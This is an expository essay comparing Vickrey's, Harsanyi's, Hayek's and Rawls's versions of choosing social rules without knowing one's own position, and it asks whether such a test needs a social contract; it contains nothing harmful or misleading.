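# Choosing Rules in Ignorance of One's Position: Vickrey, Harsanyi, Hayek and Rawls, and Whether the Test Needs a Social Contract

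## The shared test and the dispute over its basis

An ignorance test judges a society's rules by what someone would choose without knowing whose life under those rules would be theirs. For example, one inheritance law might give the whole family farm to the eldest child, while another divides it among all the children. An eldest child has an obvious reason to prefer the first law, and a younger child the second, but neither preference is much evidence of which law is better. Someone who has to choose before knowing their birth order has no such reason to favor either law. They have to consider how the eldest and the youngest would fare under each law, and whether a divided farm could still feed anyone, because they might turn out to be any of the children.

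Four thinkers proposed versions of this test. In 1945 the economist William Vickrey imagined a person deciding which of several economies to join, with an equal chance of ending up as any of its members. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1953 that a moral judgement about a society is the preference a person would have if they had an equal chance of occupying each position in it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) the philosopher John Rawls described parties who agree on principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from each of them their place in society, their talents and their aims in life. In 1976 Friedrich Hayek, an economist and political theorist, wrote that people who develop or alter rules should try to improve the chances of a person picked at random.

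Mongin (2001) writes in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that Vickrey and Harsanyi reached their versions separately. In an interview published as *John C. Harsanyi* (d'Aspremont and Hammond 2001), Harsanyi confirmed that he had not known of Vickrey's work when he wrote his own two-page paper. He learned of it later from the economist Kenneth Arrow.

Only Rawls made an agreement part of the test. Vickrey's newcomer and Harsanyi's judge deliberate alone, and Hayek's criterion includes no bargain. The economist Leland Yeager (1985) concluded in *Rights, Contract, and Utility in Policy Espousal* that if Harsanyi's method resembles Rawls's, the likeness shows that their shared idea of impartiality "need not be a distinctively contractarian one" (one resting on a social contract), although Rawls apparently took it for one. The remark is a single parenthetical sentence in a long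 defence of utilitarianism against theories of natural rights and of social contract. How much it proves depends on what a contract is supposed to add.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical agreement

Contract theorists hold that rules are justified because people did, would or could agree to them. The simplest case is actual agreement. If flatmates agree on a cleaning rota, one who skips a week has broken their word. Hardly any state began with such an agreement, and most people are born under laws that nobody asked them to accept.

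Some theorists therefore appeal to tacit agreement, inferred from conduct. A diner who orders a meal has agreed to pay for it, even if nobody mentioned money, and a citizen who stays in a country and uses its roads and courts may have accepted its laws in the same way. David Hume mocked this idea in the eighteenth century, and Yeager repeats his example of a sailor carried off to sea. The sailor does not accept the captain's authority merely by failing to jump overboard, whereas ordering a meal is evidence of agreement because the diner could have left the restaurant.

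Hypothetical agreement is what people would accept under stated conditions. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient relies on it, since the patient has not consented but surely would. Nearly all recent contract theory also relies on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* calls the question these theorists ask "doubly counterfactual", because they ask what citizens would agree to if they were consulted and were also better informed or more impartial.

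The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody, just as someone who would have lent a neighbour their car on Monday, if asked, has not actually lent it. In Rawls's original position, the parties imagine choosing behind the veil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* replies that Rawls meant this situation to show what people's existing convictions about justice commit them to, not to create new duties. On this account, if the description of the situation captures those convictions correctly, people have reason to accept the result whether or not they ever say so.

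That seems a good answer to Dworkin, but it leaves Rawls more open to Yeager's objection. If the imagined agreement is meant to discover which principles people have reason to accept, perhaps one careful person could discover them alone.

### Three claims in one remark

Yeager's sentence could support any of three claims, and they differ a good deal in strength:

1. A person can state and defend an ignorance test without a contract.
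2. The agreement in Rawls's own theory does no work.
3. No ignorance test draws its authority from agreement.

The words "need not be" fit claim 1 best. One sound example is enough to establish it, and Harsanyi's version looks like one. He identified the moral point of view with that of an impartial observer, a single imagined judge who also sympathises with everyone. Mongin places him in a tradition of impartiality that goes back to Adam Smith and the looser followers of Kant, and insists on keeping that tradition separate from social contract theories. On Mongin's account, Rawls is the awkward case because he belongs to both.

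The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the social contract, however, lists Harsanyi with Rawls among the "contractualists", on the ground that the choosers in his thought experiment already work under moral constraints such as a veil. If that is right, Yeager's inference is weakened, because Harsanyi is no longer an example of impartiality without a contract. But the label seems too generous. By the entry's own account, contract theory is distinctive because the agreement itself provides the justification, with no appeal to an independent reason or truth, and a lone observer has nobody to agree with.

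But this defence of claim 1 may prove too much, because the same complaint applies to Rawls. His parties all have the same information and reason in the same way, so the group's choice is the same as the choice any one of them would make alone. Yeager asserts claim 2 outright elsewhere in his paper, writing that Rawls's derivation of his principles involves no social contract at all.

The likeness between Harsanyi's and Rawls's arguments does not by itself establish whether the test needs a social contract. They share a device, but Rawls's argument has a further part that may matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the original position, Rawls's perspective differs from those of Hume, Smith and Kant in representing a general agreement among the members of a society rather than one person's judgement. Whether that difference changes which principles are chosen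 depends on Rawls's reasoning, not Harsanyi's.

Claim 3 is the most ambitious, because it covers every version of the test that anyone has proposed or might propose, so a single counterexample would refute it. It also depends on what "authority" means. An imagined agreement might only indicate which principles are just, as a thermometer reading indicates a fever, or it might make them just, as a vote count makes a candidate the winner. Contract theorists disagree about which. Rawls was sometimes drawn to the second view, on which whatever the parties choose is just because they chose it. His considered view, on the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is closer to the first, with the parties' choice serving as evidence of what citizens can justify to one another. On that reading, principles are just because they can be justified to everyone, which is not quite the same as their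 being agreed to but is not fully independent of agreement.

Claim 3 does not imply claim 2. Suppose the parties would reject any principle they could not bring themselves to keep once the veil lifted. Making an agreement would then narrow their choice, even if the authority of the surviving principle came from somewhere else.

### Utilitarianism

Yeager wanted utilitarianism in place of a contract. Utilitarians judge acts or rules by their effects on people's happiness or, more generally, on their utility, a measure of how well things go for a person or how strongly the person prefers them. Yeager uses "utilitarianism" broadly, for any critical examination of social rules that considers their consequences for happiness. Narrower versions differ in two respects that matter for the ignorance test.

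One question is whether to add utilities or average them. Suppose a town of 1,000 people, each with a utility of 8, considers building homes for 500 newcomers, who would each have a utility of 6, without affecting the current residents. Total utility would rise from 8,000 to 11,000, so a total utilitarian would approve. Average utility would fall from 8 to about 7.3, so an average utilitarian would not. The two views always agree when the number of people is the same under every option, which may be why writers do not always say which they mean. Mongin observes that Vickrey had the sum in mind, while Harsanyi used the average.

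The other difference is between judging single acts and judging rules. One vote almost never decides an election, and casting it may take an hour. An act utilitarian, who weighs each act by its own consequences, may well conclude that the hour is better spent elsewhere. Rule utilitarians instead ask which general rule about voting would do the most good if people followed it, and a rule of staying at home would do very badly. Harsanyi used this example in his early writing on the subject. In the interview with d'Aspremont and Hammond, he was no longer sure it was the most informative example for ethics, and he allowed that a minor duty like voting lapses when fulfilling it would cause real hardship.

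Yeager also defends rule utilitarianism. He thinks act utilitarianism is arrogant because nobody can trace all the consequences of a single act. A standard objection to utilitarians is that they would frame an innocent man to calm a violent mob. Yeager answers by asking who would have the power to do this, under what rules, and whether people could live happily in a society with such an institution. He took that answer from a paper that Rawls himself published in 1955.

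### Choosing when the outcome is unknown

A person who does not know which position will be theirs needs some way of deciding under that ignorance. The most common proposal is to maximise expected utility, that is, to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In the case of the farm, suppose there are three children. If the eldest takes everything, the eldest has a utility of 9 and the other two have 2 each. If they divide the land, some of it is wasted on fences and duplicated tools, and each child has 4. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three gets

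(1/3 × 9) + (1/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 2) ≈ 4.3

from the first law and exactly 4 from the second, and so prefers, narrowly, to let the eldest have the farm. The figure of 4.3 is also the average utility of the three children. With equal chances the two quantities are always the same, and Vickrey and Harsanyi built their route from ignorance to utilitarianism on that fact.

Maximin is a different rule, under which one chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst place has a utility of 2 under the first law and 4 under the second, so maximin favours dividing the farm. A traveller reasons in much the same way when they take the slow direct train to a wedding because the fast one has a connection they might miss.

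Maximin needs no probabilities, which is part of its appeal when there seems to be no basis for assigning any. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) sets it beside three other rules with the same advantage. Laplace's principle treats all the possibilities as equally likely, which brings back the sum above. Savage's rule minimises the largest regret one might feel afterwards. In the farm example it favours the eldest, because an eldest child would lose 5 if the farm were divided, while a younger child would lose only 2 if it were not. Hurwicz's criterion takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, and here it favours the eldest if the best case has a weight of more than two sevenths. Ignorance alone therefore does not determine which law to choose.

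A person who followed maximin in ordinary life, judging each choice only by its worst possible outcome, might never leave the house, because any trip could end in a fatal accident. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that the rule leads to absurd decisions and that Rawls was wrong to build a theory on it.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

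All of these calculations put the eldest child's 9 and a younger child's 2 on the same scale, and many economists have doubted that this is justified. One person's numbers can have a clear basis in their choices. If someone is indifferent between a weekend at home and a coin toss between a weekend in Rome and a weekend at work, then home lies halfway between the other two on that person's scale. But multiplying all of that person's numbers by ten would not change any of their choices.

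This does no harm until we compare two people's gains. Suppose two friends both want the last ticket to a concert, and someone writes down a gain of 3 for the first friend and 2 for the second. The choices the second friend makes for themselves would fit a gain of 20 equally well, and then the second friend should get the ticket. People make such comparisons all the time, as when a parent decides which child needs the new coat more. The dispute is over what, if anything, makes these comparisons correct.

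In the 1950s economists were deeply suspicious of comparing different people's utilities. Harsanyi told d'Aspremont and Hammond that he had corresponded at length with Ursula Hicks, who edited the *Review of Economic Studies*, about a paper in which he compared a person's utility before and after a change in that person's tastes. She considered even this a comparison between persons, and therefore unorthodox, but he persuaded her and she published it. Yeager, though a utilitarian, also asks how anyone would measure, compare and add the utilities of different people.

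Being able to make only some comparisons would give only partial results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the social contract, the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that incomplete comparisons can leave a set of options in which none is worse than another and none is best. Maximin does not entirely avoid the problem. It doesn't require adding up gains and losses, but somebody still has to say which of the three children is worst off.

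## Vickrey and Harsanyi on an equal chance of being anyone

### One sentence in a paper on measuring utility

Vickrey came to the ignorance test through a problem in taxation. In 1897 the economist Francis Edgeworth had asked how a government should redistribute a fixed total income to maximize the population's total utility. The answer depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to people who already have many, and economists had no convincing way to measure that. In *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, Vickrey (1945) proposed to infer it from the gambles people accept and refuse.

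Drèze (1998), in *William S. Vickrey*, illustrates the method with a person who is indifferent between a sure income of $50,000 and an even chance of $20,000 or $100,000. The sure income lies halfway between the other two on this person's utility scale, just as the weekend at home lay halfway between Rome and work. If we give $20,000 a utility of 0 and $50,000 a utility of 1, $100,000 has a utility of 2.

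Vickrey connected one person's gambles to the distribution of income among many people in a single sentence about a newcomer with "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member" of whichever economy they join. He wrote that this newcomer would pick the distribution with the greatest total utility, provided that "utility" means the quantity whose expected value people maximise when they take risks.

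In an example using Drèze's numbers, two economies have two members each. In the unequal one, one member has $20,000 and the other $100,000, while in the equal one both have $50,000. The expected utility is 1 in either case, so the chooser is indifferent, although the unequal economy has $20,000 more in total. If the equal economy paid each member $55,000 instead, the chooser would prefer it, even though its total income would still be $10,000 lower. Caution about their own income thus leads the chooser to favour equality between people.

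Vickrey also saw that Edgeworth should not have treated total income as fixed, because a heavy income tax may lead people to work less. Vickrey's chooser can allow for this because they compare whole economies, not just ways of dividing one sum. Vickrey formulated the problem of finding the best tax schedule mathematically but did not solve it. James Mirrlees solved it twenty-five years later, and the two shared the 1996 Nobel memorial prize in economics.

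Vickrey therefore used the test for a fairly modest purpose in 1945. He took the aim of maximising total utility from Edgeworth, and used the imagined choice to explain why attitudes to risk could supply the right measure of utility. He was not trying to say what makes a judgement moral. Mongin points out that he gave no reason why the chooser should have equal chances. A likely reason is that unequal chances would give some people's utility more weight. If the chooser had a two-thirds chance of being one member and a one-third chance of being the other, the first member's utility would count twice as much, and the result would no longer match Edgeworth's total. But that reason will persuade only someone who already wants to maximise the total.

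Vickrey returned to the idea in *Utility, Strategy, and Social Decision Rules* (1960). The paper opens with Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. This time the chooser is a prospective immigrant who is considering several communities and does not know what income they would earn in each. Mongin calls this a brilliant illustration of the 1945 argument and notes that the chooser still cares only about income.

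Vickrey's example of an immigrant makes the ignorance easier to imagine, because people who move abroad are unsure what they will earn, but they are rarely as unsure as the test requires. A surgeon who emigrates may drive a taxi for a few years, but still has a much better chance of a high income than a farmhand who makes the same move. Equal chances are therefore Vickrey's stipulation and do not follow from the example.

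### Harsanyi's definition of a moral judgement

Harsanyi started from the question Vickrey had not addressed. His first paper on the subject, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-Taking* (1953), identified the foundations of morality with "nonegoistic impersonal judgments of preference". He then described how anyone could reach such a judgement about a distribution of income, by choosing in complete ignorance of "his own position, and the position of those near to his heart". The ignorance has to cover loved ones because a father who knew nothing about his own place, but knew that his daughter was a nurse, would still have a reason to favour rules that pay nurses well.

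Harsanyi added that a person would be in this state of ignorance if they had the same chance of getting each position, from the first to the last. Mongin separates two steps here, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal chances, and thinks neither is logically necessary. The second step looks weaker, since people are often ignorant of something without thinking every possibility equally likely.

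Harsanyi gave the fullest account of what the test is for in a 1977 essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Suppose a man says he prefers capitalism because it has made him a millionaire, whereas under socialism he would probably be a badly paid minor official. Harsanyi thought this preference might be very reasonable, but that nobody would call it a moral judgement. It would become one if the man compared the two systems assuming he was equally likely to occupy any position in either.

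According to the 1977 essay, the millionaire only has to try his best to disregard the fact that he is a millionaire, not forget it. This makes the veil less mysterious than it can sound. When a judge tells jurors to ignore evidence that should not have come up in court, they can follow the instruction without losing their memories, though they may follow it badly.

Harsanyi's view implies that everyone has two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour, and in most people they give extra weight to themselves, their families and their friends. Moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight, and they guide people's thinking only in the "possibly very rare" moments when they deliberately take up an impartial attitude. For example, a homeowner may want the new runway anywhere but beside her own house, but may also judge that it should go there when she considers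 everyone who would live near each site. Harsanyi's theory identifies the second preference as her moral one, but does not predict that she will vote for that site.

### Keeping one's own tastes, or taking on someone else's

Vickrey's chooser does not know what their income will be but does know what they would like to spend it on. In 1953 Harsanyi's chooser was hard to tell apart from Vickrey's. The difference appeared two years later in a footnote to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, where Harsanyi extended the chooser's ignorance from social and economic conditions to tastes. He wrote that the chooser ought to judge each position by the "attitudes and tastes of the individual actually holding this position".

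This can change the answer. Suppose a society has two members. One is an amateur pilot, who is miserable in any year when she can't afford to fly. The other is a keen walker, who needs little more than a pair of boots. Suppose also that we can put their utilities on a common scale:

| Income | Pilot's utility | Walker's utility |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1 | 7 |
| $50,000 | 2 | 9 |
| $70,000 | 8 | 10 |

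Even rules would give each of them $50,000. Uneven rules would give the pilot $70,000 and the walker $30,000.

If the walker is Vickrey's chooser, he keeps his own tastes and asks only which income he might get. The even rules give him 9 for certain, and the uneven rules give him an equal chance of 7 or 10, averaging 8.5, so he prefers the even rules. The pilot, who also keeps her own tastes, gets 2 from the even rules and an average of 4.5 from the uneven ones, so she prefers the uneven rules. They disagree even though neither knows who will get which income.

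Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being the pilot, with the pilot's income and her love of flying, or the walker, with his income and his boots. The even rules now give an average of (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5, and the uneven rules give (8 + 7) / 2 = 7.5. The walker and the pilot both reach this result if they accept the figures in the table, but each must first decide whether it is better to be the pilot on $70,000 or the walker on $30,000. Philosophers and economists call this an extended preference, a preference between being one person in one social state and being another person in another. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, describes Harsanyi as treating personal identity itself as risky.

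Vickrey could avoid the disagreement by assuming that everyone has the same attitude to risk, and Mongin's reconstruction of his argument reaches a utilitarian result only with that assumption. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik criticised Vickrey for this in 1968. The assumption is hard to defend, since some people buy lottery tickets and others insure their telephones. Vickrey did recognise that tastes differ, as his 1960 paper has a section on interpersonal comparisons and differences in tastes.

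More fundamentally, Mongin doubts that people who judge every position by their own preferences are impartial enough for their verdict to count as a moral one, even if they do not know which position they will hold. The walker in the example seems to support this doubt. He does not favour himself, but he treats the pilot as if she were a walker with a different income.

Mongin also suggests why Vickrey might have missed the problem. If total income is fixed, and each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, then equal incomes maximise the total of any one chooser's utilities, so it doesn't matter whose tastes the chooser has. But Vickrey wanted to study cases where taxes affect how much people work. In those cases the chooser has to decide how much income a society should give up for equality, and a cautious chooser would give up more than a bold one.

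### How to judge another person's life

Harsanyi's version raises another difficulty, because the chooser must know how good a life is for the person living it. He gave the example of someone who hates seafood and wrongly concludes that a devoted fish eater cannot be enjoying dinner. He thought we should instead imagine having the other person's tastes, education, background and psychological make-up, and then ask how satisfying the meal would be. This method depends on what he called the similarity postulate, the assumption that people's basic reactions to the same situation are much alike once we allow for these differences.

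Harsanyi admitted that nobody can test this postulate by observation, since nobody has direct access to another person's feelings. He argued that we already rely on it when we assume other people have feelings at all. No observation could rule out that everyone else is a mindless robot, but believing this would be absurd. He thought it illogical to accept that other people enjoy a good dinner and then refuse to say roughly how much they enjoy it.

 

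The comparison gives stronger support to the belief that other people enjoy their dinners than to any estimate of how much they enjoy them. You can be certain that a friend likes the meal and have no idea whether she likes it twice as much as you do. Harsanyi claimed only that people often cannot avoid making such estimates, not that they are good at them.

Harsanyi also wanted the chooser to take on only a person's "true" preferences, those the person would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. A patient who wants a useless medicine because he believes it will cure him does not truly prefer it. This correction would not obviously remove the pilot's love of flying, though, and some readers will object that the walker should not have to live on less because the pilot's hobby is expensive.

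### Who had read whom

Harsanyi wrote in the 1977 essay, well before his interview with d'Aspremont and Hammond, that his work was independent of Vickrey's and that Rawls had later proposed a very similar model "again independently". Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, dates Rawls's earliest published formulation to 1957, four years after Harsanyi's first paper.

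Drèze says that Vickrey's thought experiment is the basis of modern utilitarianism and that Rawls used the same experiment under another name. Mongin rejects a similar claim by the editors of Vickrey's selected papers, because he thinks Vickrey's analysis has no ethical significance without the special kind of preference that Harsanyi introduced. Vickrey deserves credit for publishing the thought experiment first. But Drèze overstates its similarity to Rawls's version, since Vickrey's chooser has known tastes and equal chances, and Rawls's parties have neither.

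### Smith, Kant and the absence of an agreement

In 1977 Harsanyi wrote that his theory drew on three traditions in moral philosophy. From Adam Smith he took the impartial but sympathetic spectator. In his version, the spectator is impartial because he assumes an equal chance of being anyone, and sympathetic because he imagines having other people's tastes. From Kant he took the requirement that moral rules be universal, so if I think that others should repay the money they borrow from me, I must accept that I should repay what I borrow from them. He said that he drew most on the utilitarians, among them Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Edgeworth.

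That list does not include a social contract. Harsanyi had already separated utilitarianism and contract theory into two traditions in his 1975 article against maximin, and his own theory belongs to the utilitarian one. Contract theorists also claim Kant, but Harsanyi used him only for a demand of consistency, and a lender can notice that they are being inconsistent without making an agreement with anybody.

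Harsanyi's division of the theory of rational behaviour supports the same conclusion. He distinguished the study of individual decisions from game theory, which deals with two or more people who each pursue their own objectives, and from ethics, which deals with the common interests of society. Bargaining normally belongs to game theory, where Harsanyi had done important work, yet he modelled moral judgement as one person's decision under risk. He is therefore unlikely to have left out an agreement because he had not thought of one.

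Harsanyi does use the word "agree" in the 1977 essay, where he wrote that different people's moral preferences will tend to be identical if they agree in their factual assumptions about one another's utilities. He means that they hold the same beliefs, as two doctors do when they agree on a diagnosis. The doctors have not promised anything, and the patient's illness does not depend on their agreement.

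Vickrey's language comes slightly closer to a contract, because his chooser selects an economy to "become a member of", and an immigrant who joins a community arguably consents to its rules. But the immigrant does not negotiate those rules with the residents, and Vickrey does not say that joining creates an obligation to obey them. He uses the choice to rank distributions of income.

Harsanyi went further and allowed the judge to be an interested outsider who will never belong to the society. He thought the same reasoning applied, and that this version was a modern restatement of Smith's spectator. A foreigner comparing two countries' inheritance laws can therefore use the test as well as a citizen can, though it would be odd to call the foreigner a party to either country's social contract.

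Harsanyi said that his model and Rawls's rested on "almost identical qualitative assumptions". He traced their different conclusions to Rawls's refusal to use numerical probabilities and, above all, to Rawls's use of maximin. He did not mention the agreement among Rawls's parties as a difference, which suggests that he thought the agreement added nothing, as Yeager would argue eight years later. But Harsanyi gave no argument for that here, and Rawls had his own reasons for wanting the parties to agree.

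## Hayek on the chances of anyone selected at random

Vickrey and Harsanyi both gave their chooser a calculation to make. Hayek (1982) proposed a similar choice in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* but thought that nobody could ever make the calculation. He wrote that people who alter or develop rules of conduct should try to improve "as much as possible the chances of anyone selected at random". This person-at-random criterion comes from the second of the book's three volumes, which he first published separately in 1976. He also put the criterion in terms of our children, suggesting that the best society is the one where we would prefer to place them if we knew that a lottery would decide their position in it.

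### Where the idea came from

Hayek had the idea well before 1976. In the preface to the second volume, he explained that he had essentially finished the volume six or seven years earlier, except for a chapter on social justice that he later rewrote. The criterion is in a different chapter, so he had probably written it by about 1970, shortly before Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*. Yeager cites similar passages from works Hayek published in 1967 and 1978.

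In a note, Hayek traced his way of seeing the problem to London in the summer of 1940, when he thought German bombs might soon kill him and destroy everything he could use to support his family. Several neutral countries offered to place his small children with families he did not know, where they would presumably stay if he died. He therefore had to compare the United States, Argentina and Sweden as places to grow up, without knowing what sort of household his children would join. If he remembered this correctly some thirty years later, he was thinking along these lines before Vickrey's 1945 paper, although Vickrey published first.

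The notes to these pages do not cite Vickrey, Harsanyi or Rawls. One describes a graph of people's chances of earning various incomes, another discusses American incomes, and the third contains the story about London. Vickrey and Harsanyi do not appear in the book's index of authors, and Rawls is not listed there for these pages. Hayek knew some of Rawls's earlier essays and mentions them elsewhere in the volume.

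### Chances without numbers

Hayek preferred the word "chances" to "probabilities" because "probabilities" suggests figures, and nobody will have them. He had two layers of uncertainty in mind. A child may be born to a farm labourer or to a doctor, and then the labourer's child and the doctor's child may each do well or badly. Suppose that three quarters of children have labourers for parents and a 10 per cent chance of a comfortable income, while the other quarter have doctors for parents and a 60 per cent chance. A child picked at random then has a chance of

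(3/4 × 10) + (1/4 × 60) = 22.5 per cent.

Hayek thought that real legislators can never do this calculation. A law that makes debts easier to collect may encourage a lender to finance a new bakery, but the legislators who vote for it don't know which lender, baker or town. They can only judge whether the law adds to the number of good opportunities that someone is likely to get.

This makes Hayek less like Harsanyi than Yeager's comparison of the two suggests. Hayek seems to share Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption, since picking a person at random gives everyone the same chance of selection. But Harsanyi's observer also attaches a utility to each position, which Hayek's legislator cannot do.

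Without figures, we cannot always tell whether a rule improves the prospects of a child picked at random. If it improves the prospects of both the labourers' children and the doctors' children, it must also improve that child's prospects, whatever the proportions of the two groups. But if it helps the labourers' children and harms the doctors', we need at least rough figures to judge, and Hayek says we do not have them.

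Hayek often wrote as if everyone's prospects would rise together. In one heading, he wrote that the law should aim "to improve equally the chances of all". But he also said in a note that everyone's chances will increase most under principles that raise the general level of incomes without regard to who moves up or down. He supported this with American figures showing that someone with an income just above the middle in 1940 could have fallen well below the middle by 1960 and still have had a higher income than before.

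The political theorist Andrew Lister (2011), in *The ‘Mirage’ of Social Justice*, replies that this is no longer true of the United States, because the lowest incomes have stopped growing faster than the highest. He also objects to the step from everyone's chances to the average, because an average can rise while some people's chances stay very poor or get worse. Average income also does not measure average opportunity, since an extra $50,000 gives many more opportunities to someone who earns $50,000 than to someone who earns $950,000. These objections seem sound, and they leave it unclear exactly what Hayek wanted to maximize.

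### Why the chooser places children

Hayek first described someone choosing a society in which pure chance would decide their own starting position. He then said it was better to imagine choosing for one's children, because adults' choices would depend on skills and tastes they have already acquired. A trained violinist, for example, would look for a country with good orchestras, even without knowing what income to expect there.

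Hayek had noticed this in his own case. In 1940 he was an established scholar in his early forties, and he believed, perhaps wrongly, that his reputation and his connections in a certain class would count for more in Europe than in America. His children had no reputation. For their sake he preferred the United States, because it lacked the sharp social distinctions that favoured him.

Small children suit the test better than Vickrey's immigrant, who usually has some idea of how much their skills will earn. Using children also partly avoids the disagreement between the pilot and the walker, because the parents in Hayek's test choose for someone whose tastes have yet to form. But the parents have tastes of their own. A mother who loves music may choose a country with a rich musical life for her daughter, who might have been happier in one with good sailing. Hayek did not say how parents should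 compare the different people their child might become, so his test still faces the problem of extended preferences.

Harsanyi's chooser does not know the positions of the people he cares about. Hayek's parents know they are choosing for their own child, and their love gives them a reason to choose carefully. They cannot favour the child by steering it towards a good position, because the lottery decides where it ends up. But their love may still affect their choice, since many parents are more cautious with a child's future than with their own and would prefer a safer society for the child than for themselves.

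Hayek expected the lottery to change some people's minds. A man might think that nobody has ever lived better than the landed aristocracy, and would choose a society with such a class if he were sure that his children would belong to it. If their places were drawn by lot, they would be much more likely to become farm labourers. Hayek thought that the man would probably then choose an industrial society, which has fewer great prizes but offers most people better prospects. He also thought that very few parents would choose strict equality. Both claims are guesses, and he gave no evidence for them beyond his own experience.

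At the end of his note about London, Hayek added that he had tacitly assumed that his children would live with a white family in America, not a Black one. This was realistic for his own children. But a child placed in American society by lottery might have grown up under racial segregation, and leaving out that possibility made the country look better than it should have. Hayek deserves some credit for admitting the assumption, which shows how easily a chooser can hold on to one fact about their position while trying to ignore the rest.

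### Why the test applies to rules and not to incomes

Vickrey's newcomer ranks distributions of income. Hayek refused to use his own criterion for that and applied it only to general rules that will stay in force for a long time. He explained why with an example of several mothers and one doctor. Once their children are desperately ill, the mothers will never agree which child the doctor should see first. Before anyone falls ill, they will readily agree that the doctor should follow whatever regular order lets him work most efficiently, because this gives every child a better chance, even though he will still have to see one of them last.

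People who argue over a list of actual incomes are like the mothers after the children have fallen ill, because everyone already knows who stands to gain. Hayek also thought that nobody in a market decides what those incomes will be. Suppose that barbers charge $3 for a haircut in one city and $2 in another. A barber moves from the cheaper city to the more expensive one and charges $2.50. He earns more and his customers pay less, but the established barbers lose income through no fault of their own. To protect them, the government would have to keep him out, denying him the kind of opportunity that gave them their own position.

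On Hayek's account, people also learn from such losses where others need their work less. If the government compensated people for them every time, they would have little reason to look for better uses of their skills, and everyone's prospects would suffer. A market therefore rewards people for supplying what others want now, and someone who has worked hard for years may still earn very little.

The same reasoning led Hayek to recommend that judges deliberately ignore whom a rule helps or harms in a particular case. A judge may know that a rule will harm a sympathetic widow and benefit a rich landlord, but should apply it anyway, because people can only rely on rules that judges apply consistently. This is close to Harsanyi's approach, in which a millionaire knows his own position but tries to disregard it.

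Lister argues that this proves less than Hayek supposed. It rules out paying each person what he or she deserves, since no general rule could guarantee that and leave people free to trade. But a general rule can affect how many poor positions a society has, and how poor they are, without naming anyone who will fill them. Inheritance law and public money for schools both do this. Hayek conceded that it might seem reasonable to frame laws that especially help people with poor chances, but thought that general rules could rarely do it. Lister answers that public schooling and income support do. Hayek himself saw much to be said for public funding of schools, and he accepted a guaranteed minimum income outside the market. Lister seems right, then, that parents could use the person-at-random criterion to compare the ranges of positions that different rules produce.

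### "More verbal than substantial"

Hayek said in his preface that he would not discuss *A Theory of Justice* at length, because his differences with Rawls seemed "more verbal than substantial". This is surprising, since his volume attacks the whole idea of social justice and Rawls's book offers a theory of it.

The agreement with Rawls that Hayek described concerned what principles of justice apply to, not the likeness between Hayek's lottery and Rawls's veil of ignorance. He quoted a 1963 essay in which Rawls said that it is a mistake to try to pick out particular distributions as just. According to that essay, principles of justice set limits on institutions, and if institutions respect them, we may accept the resulting distribution as just, whatever it is. Hayek wrote that he had been arguing more or less the same thing and regretted only that Rawls called it "social justice". He also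 thought that readers who found support for socialism in Rawls's later book had misunderstood it.

Hayek added that he knew of no equally clear statement of the point in *A Theory of Justice*. Lister points out that the book contains one, under the name of pure procedural justice. If people freely make a bet on fair terms, the winner is entitled to the money, and we do not need to ask whether the winner deserved it. Rawls thought about incomes in a similar way.

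Lister illustrates this with two gardeners who have equal talent and equal land. Ian works long hours because he wants a big television, while Christine prefers to walk in the woods. If the rules of property, tax and inheritance are just, Rawls has no objection to Ian ending up richer, and Hayek could agree. But Rawls also held that the rules are just only if they secure fair equality of opportunity and allow only those inequalities that raise the lowest social position. Hayek's description of their agreement leaves out these two conditions.

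Hayek may not have studied Rawls's book closely enough. He wrote that when he revised his chapter on social justice, he no longer had easy access to a good library and could not take systematic account of recent work on the subject. In the preface to his third volume, he recalled hesitating to publish the second without taking full account of Rawls's book.

Lister's main conclusion is that Hayek was a "closet Rawlsian" who avoided egalitarian results by making doubtful claims about what is feasible, not that he misread Rawls. For example, Hayek argued that any serious attempt to equalise opportunity would create demands for more, until the government controlled everything that affects a person's life. Many countries have paid for public schools for generations without coming close to such control. But "closet Rawlsian" goes too far, because by Lister's own account Rawls cared more about the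 lowest position than Hayek did, and worried more that the rich would come to control politics. The difference over the lowest position is more than verbal, because it determines how much the poorest people may lose so that others can gain.

### Utility, universal rules or an implicit contract

Yeager reads Hayek as a utilitarian who follows Hume rather than Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to add up pleasures and pains. Lister mentions John Gray, Steven Lukes and David Johnston as others who find a utilitarian principle in Hayek. The best evidence for their view comes from the chapter in which Hayek attacks utilitarianism. He allowed that we may aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number, as long as we don't imagine that we can calculate the total. He added that the most we can do is increase the opportunities of an unknown person picked at random. In that passage, the criterion looks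 like a practical substitute for a utilitarian aim.

Hayek also accepted that his approach was utilitarian in a wide sense, which covers anyone willing to ask what existing rules are good for. Yeager uses the word in much the same way. But Hayek himself used it more narrowly and rejected both of the main versions. He thought that act utilitarianism requires people to know all the effects of their actions, and that people who knew so much would not need rules. He objected to rule utilitarianism because the usefulness of one rule depends on which other rules people follow. Anyone who calculates it has to take those other rules for granted, so no such calculation could justify the whole system. Yeager describes Hayek as preferring rule utilitarianism to act utilitarianism and remarks that the terms are not Hayek's. In 1976, however, Hayek discussed both terms and accepted neither view.

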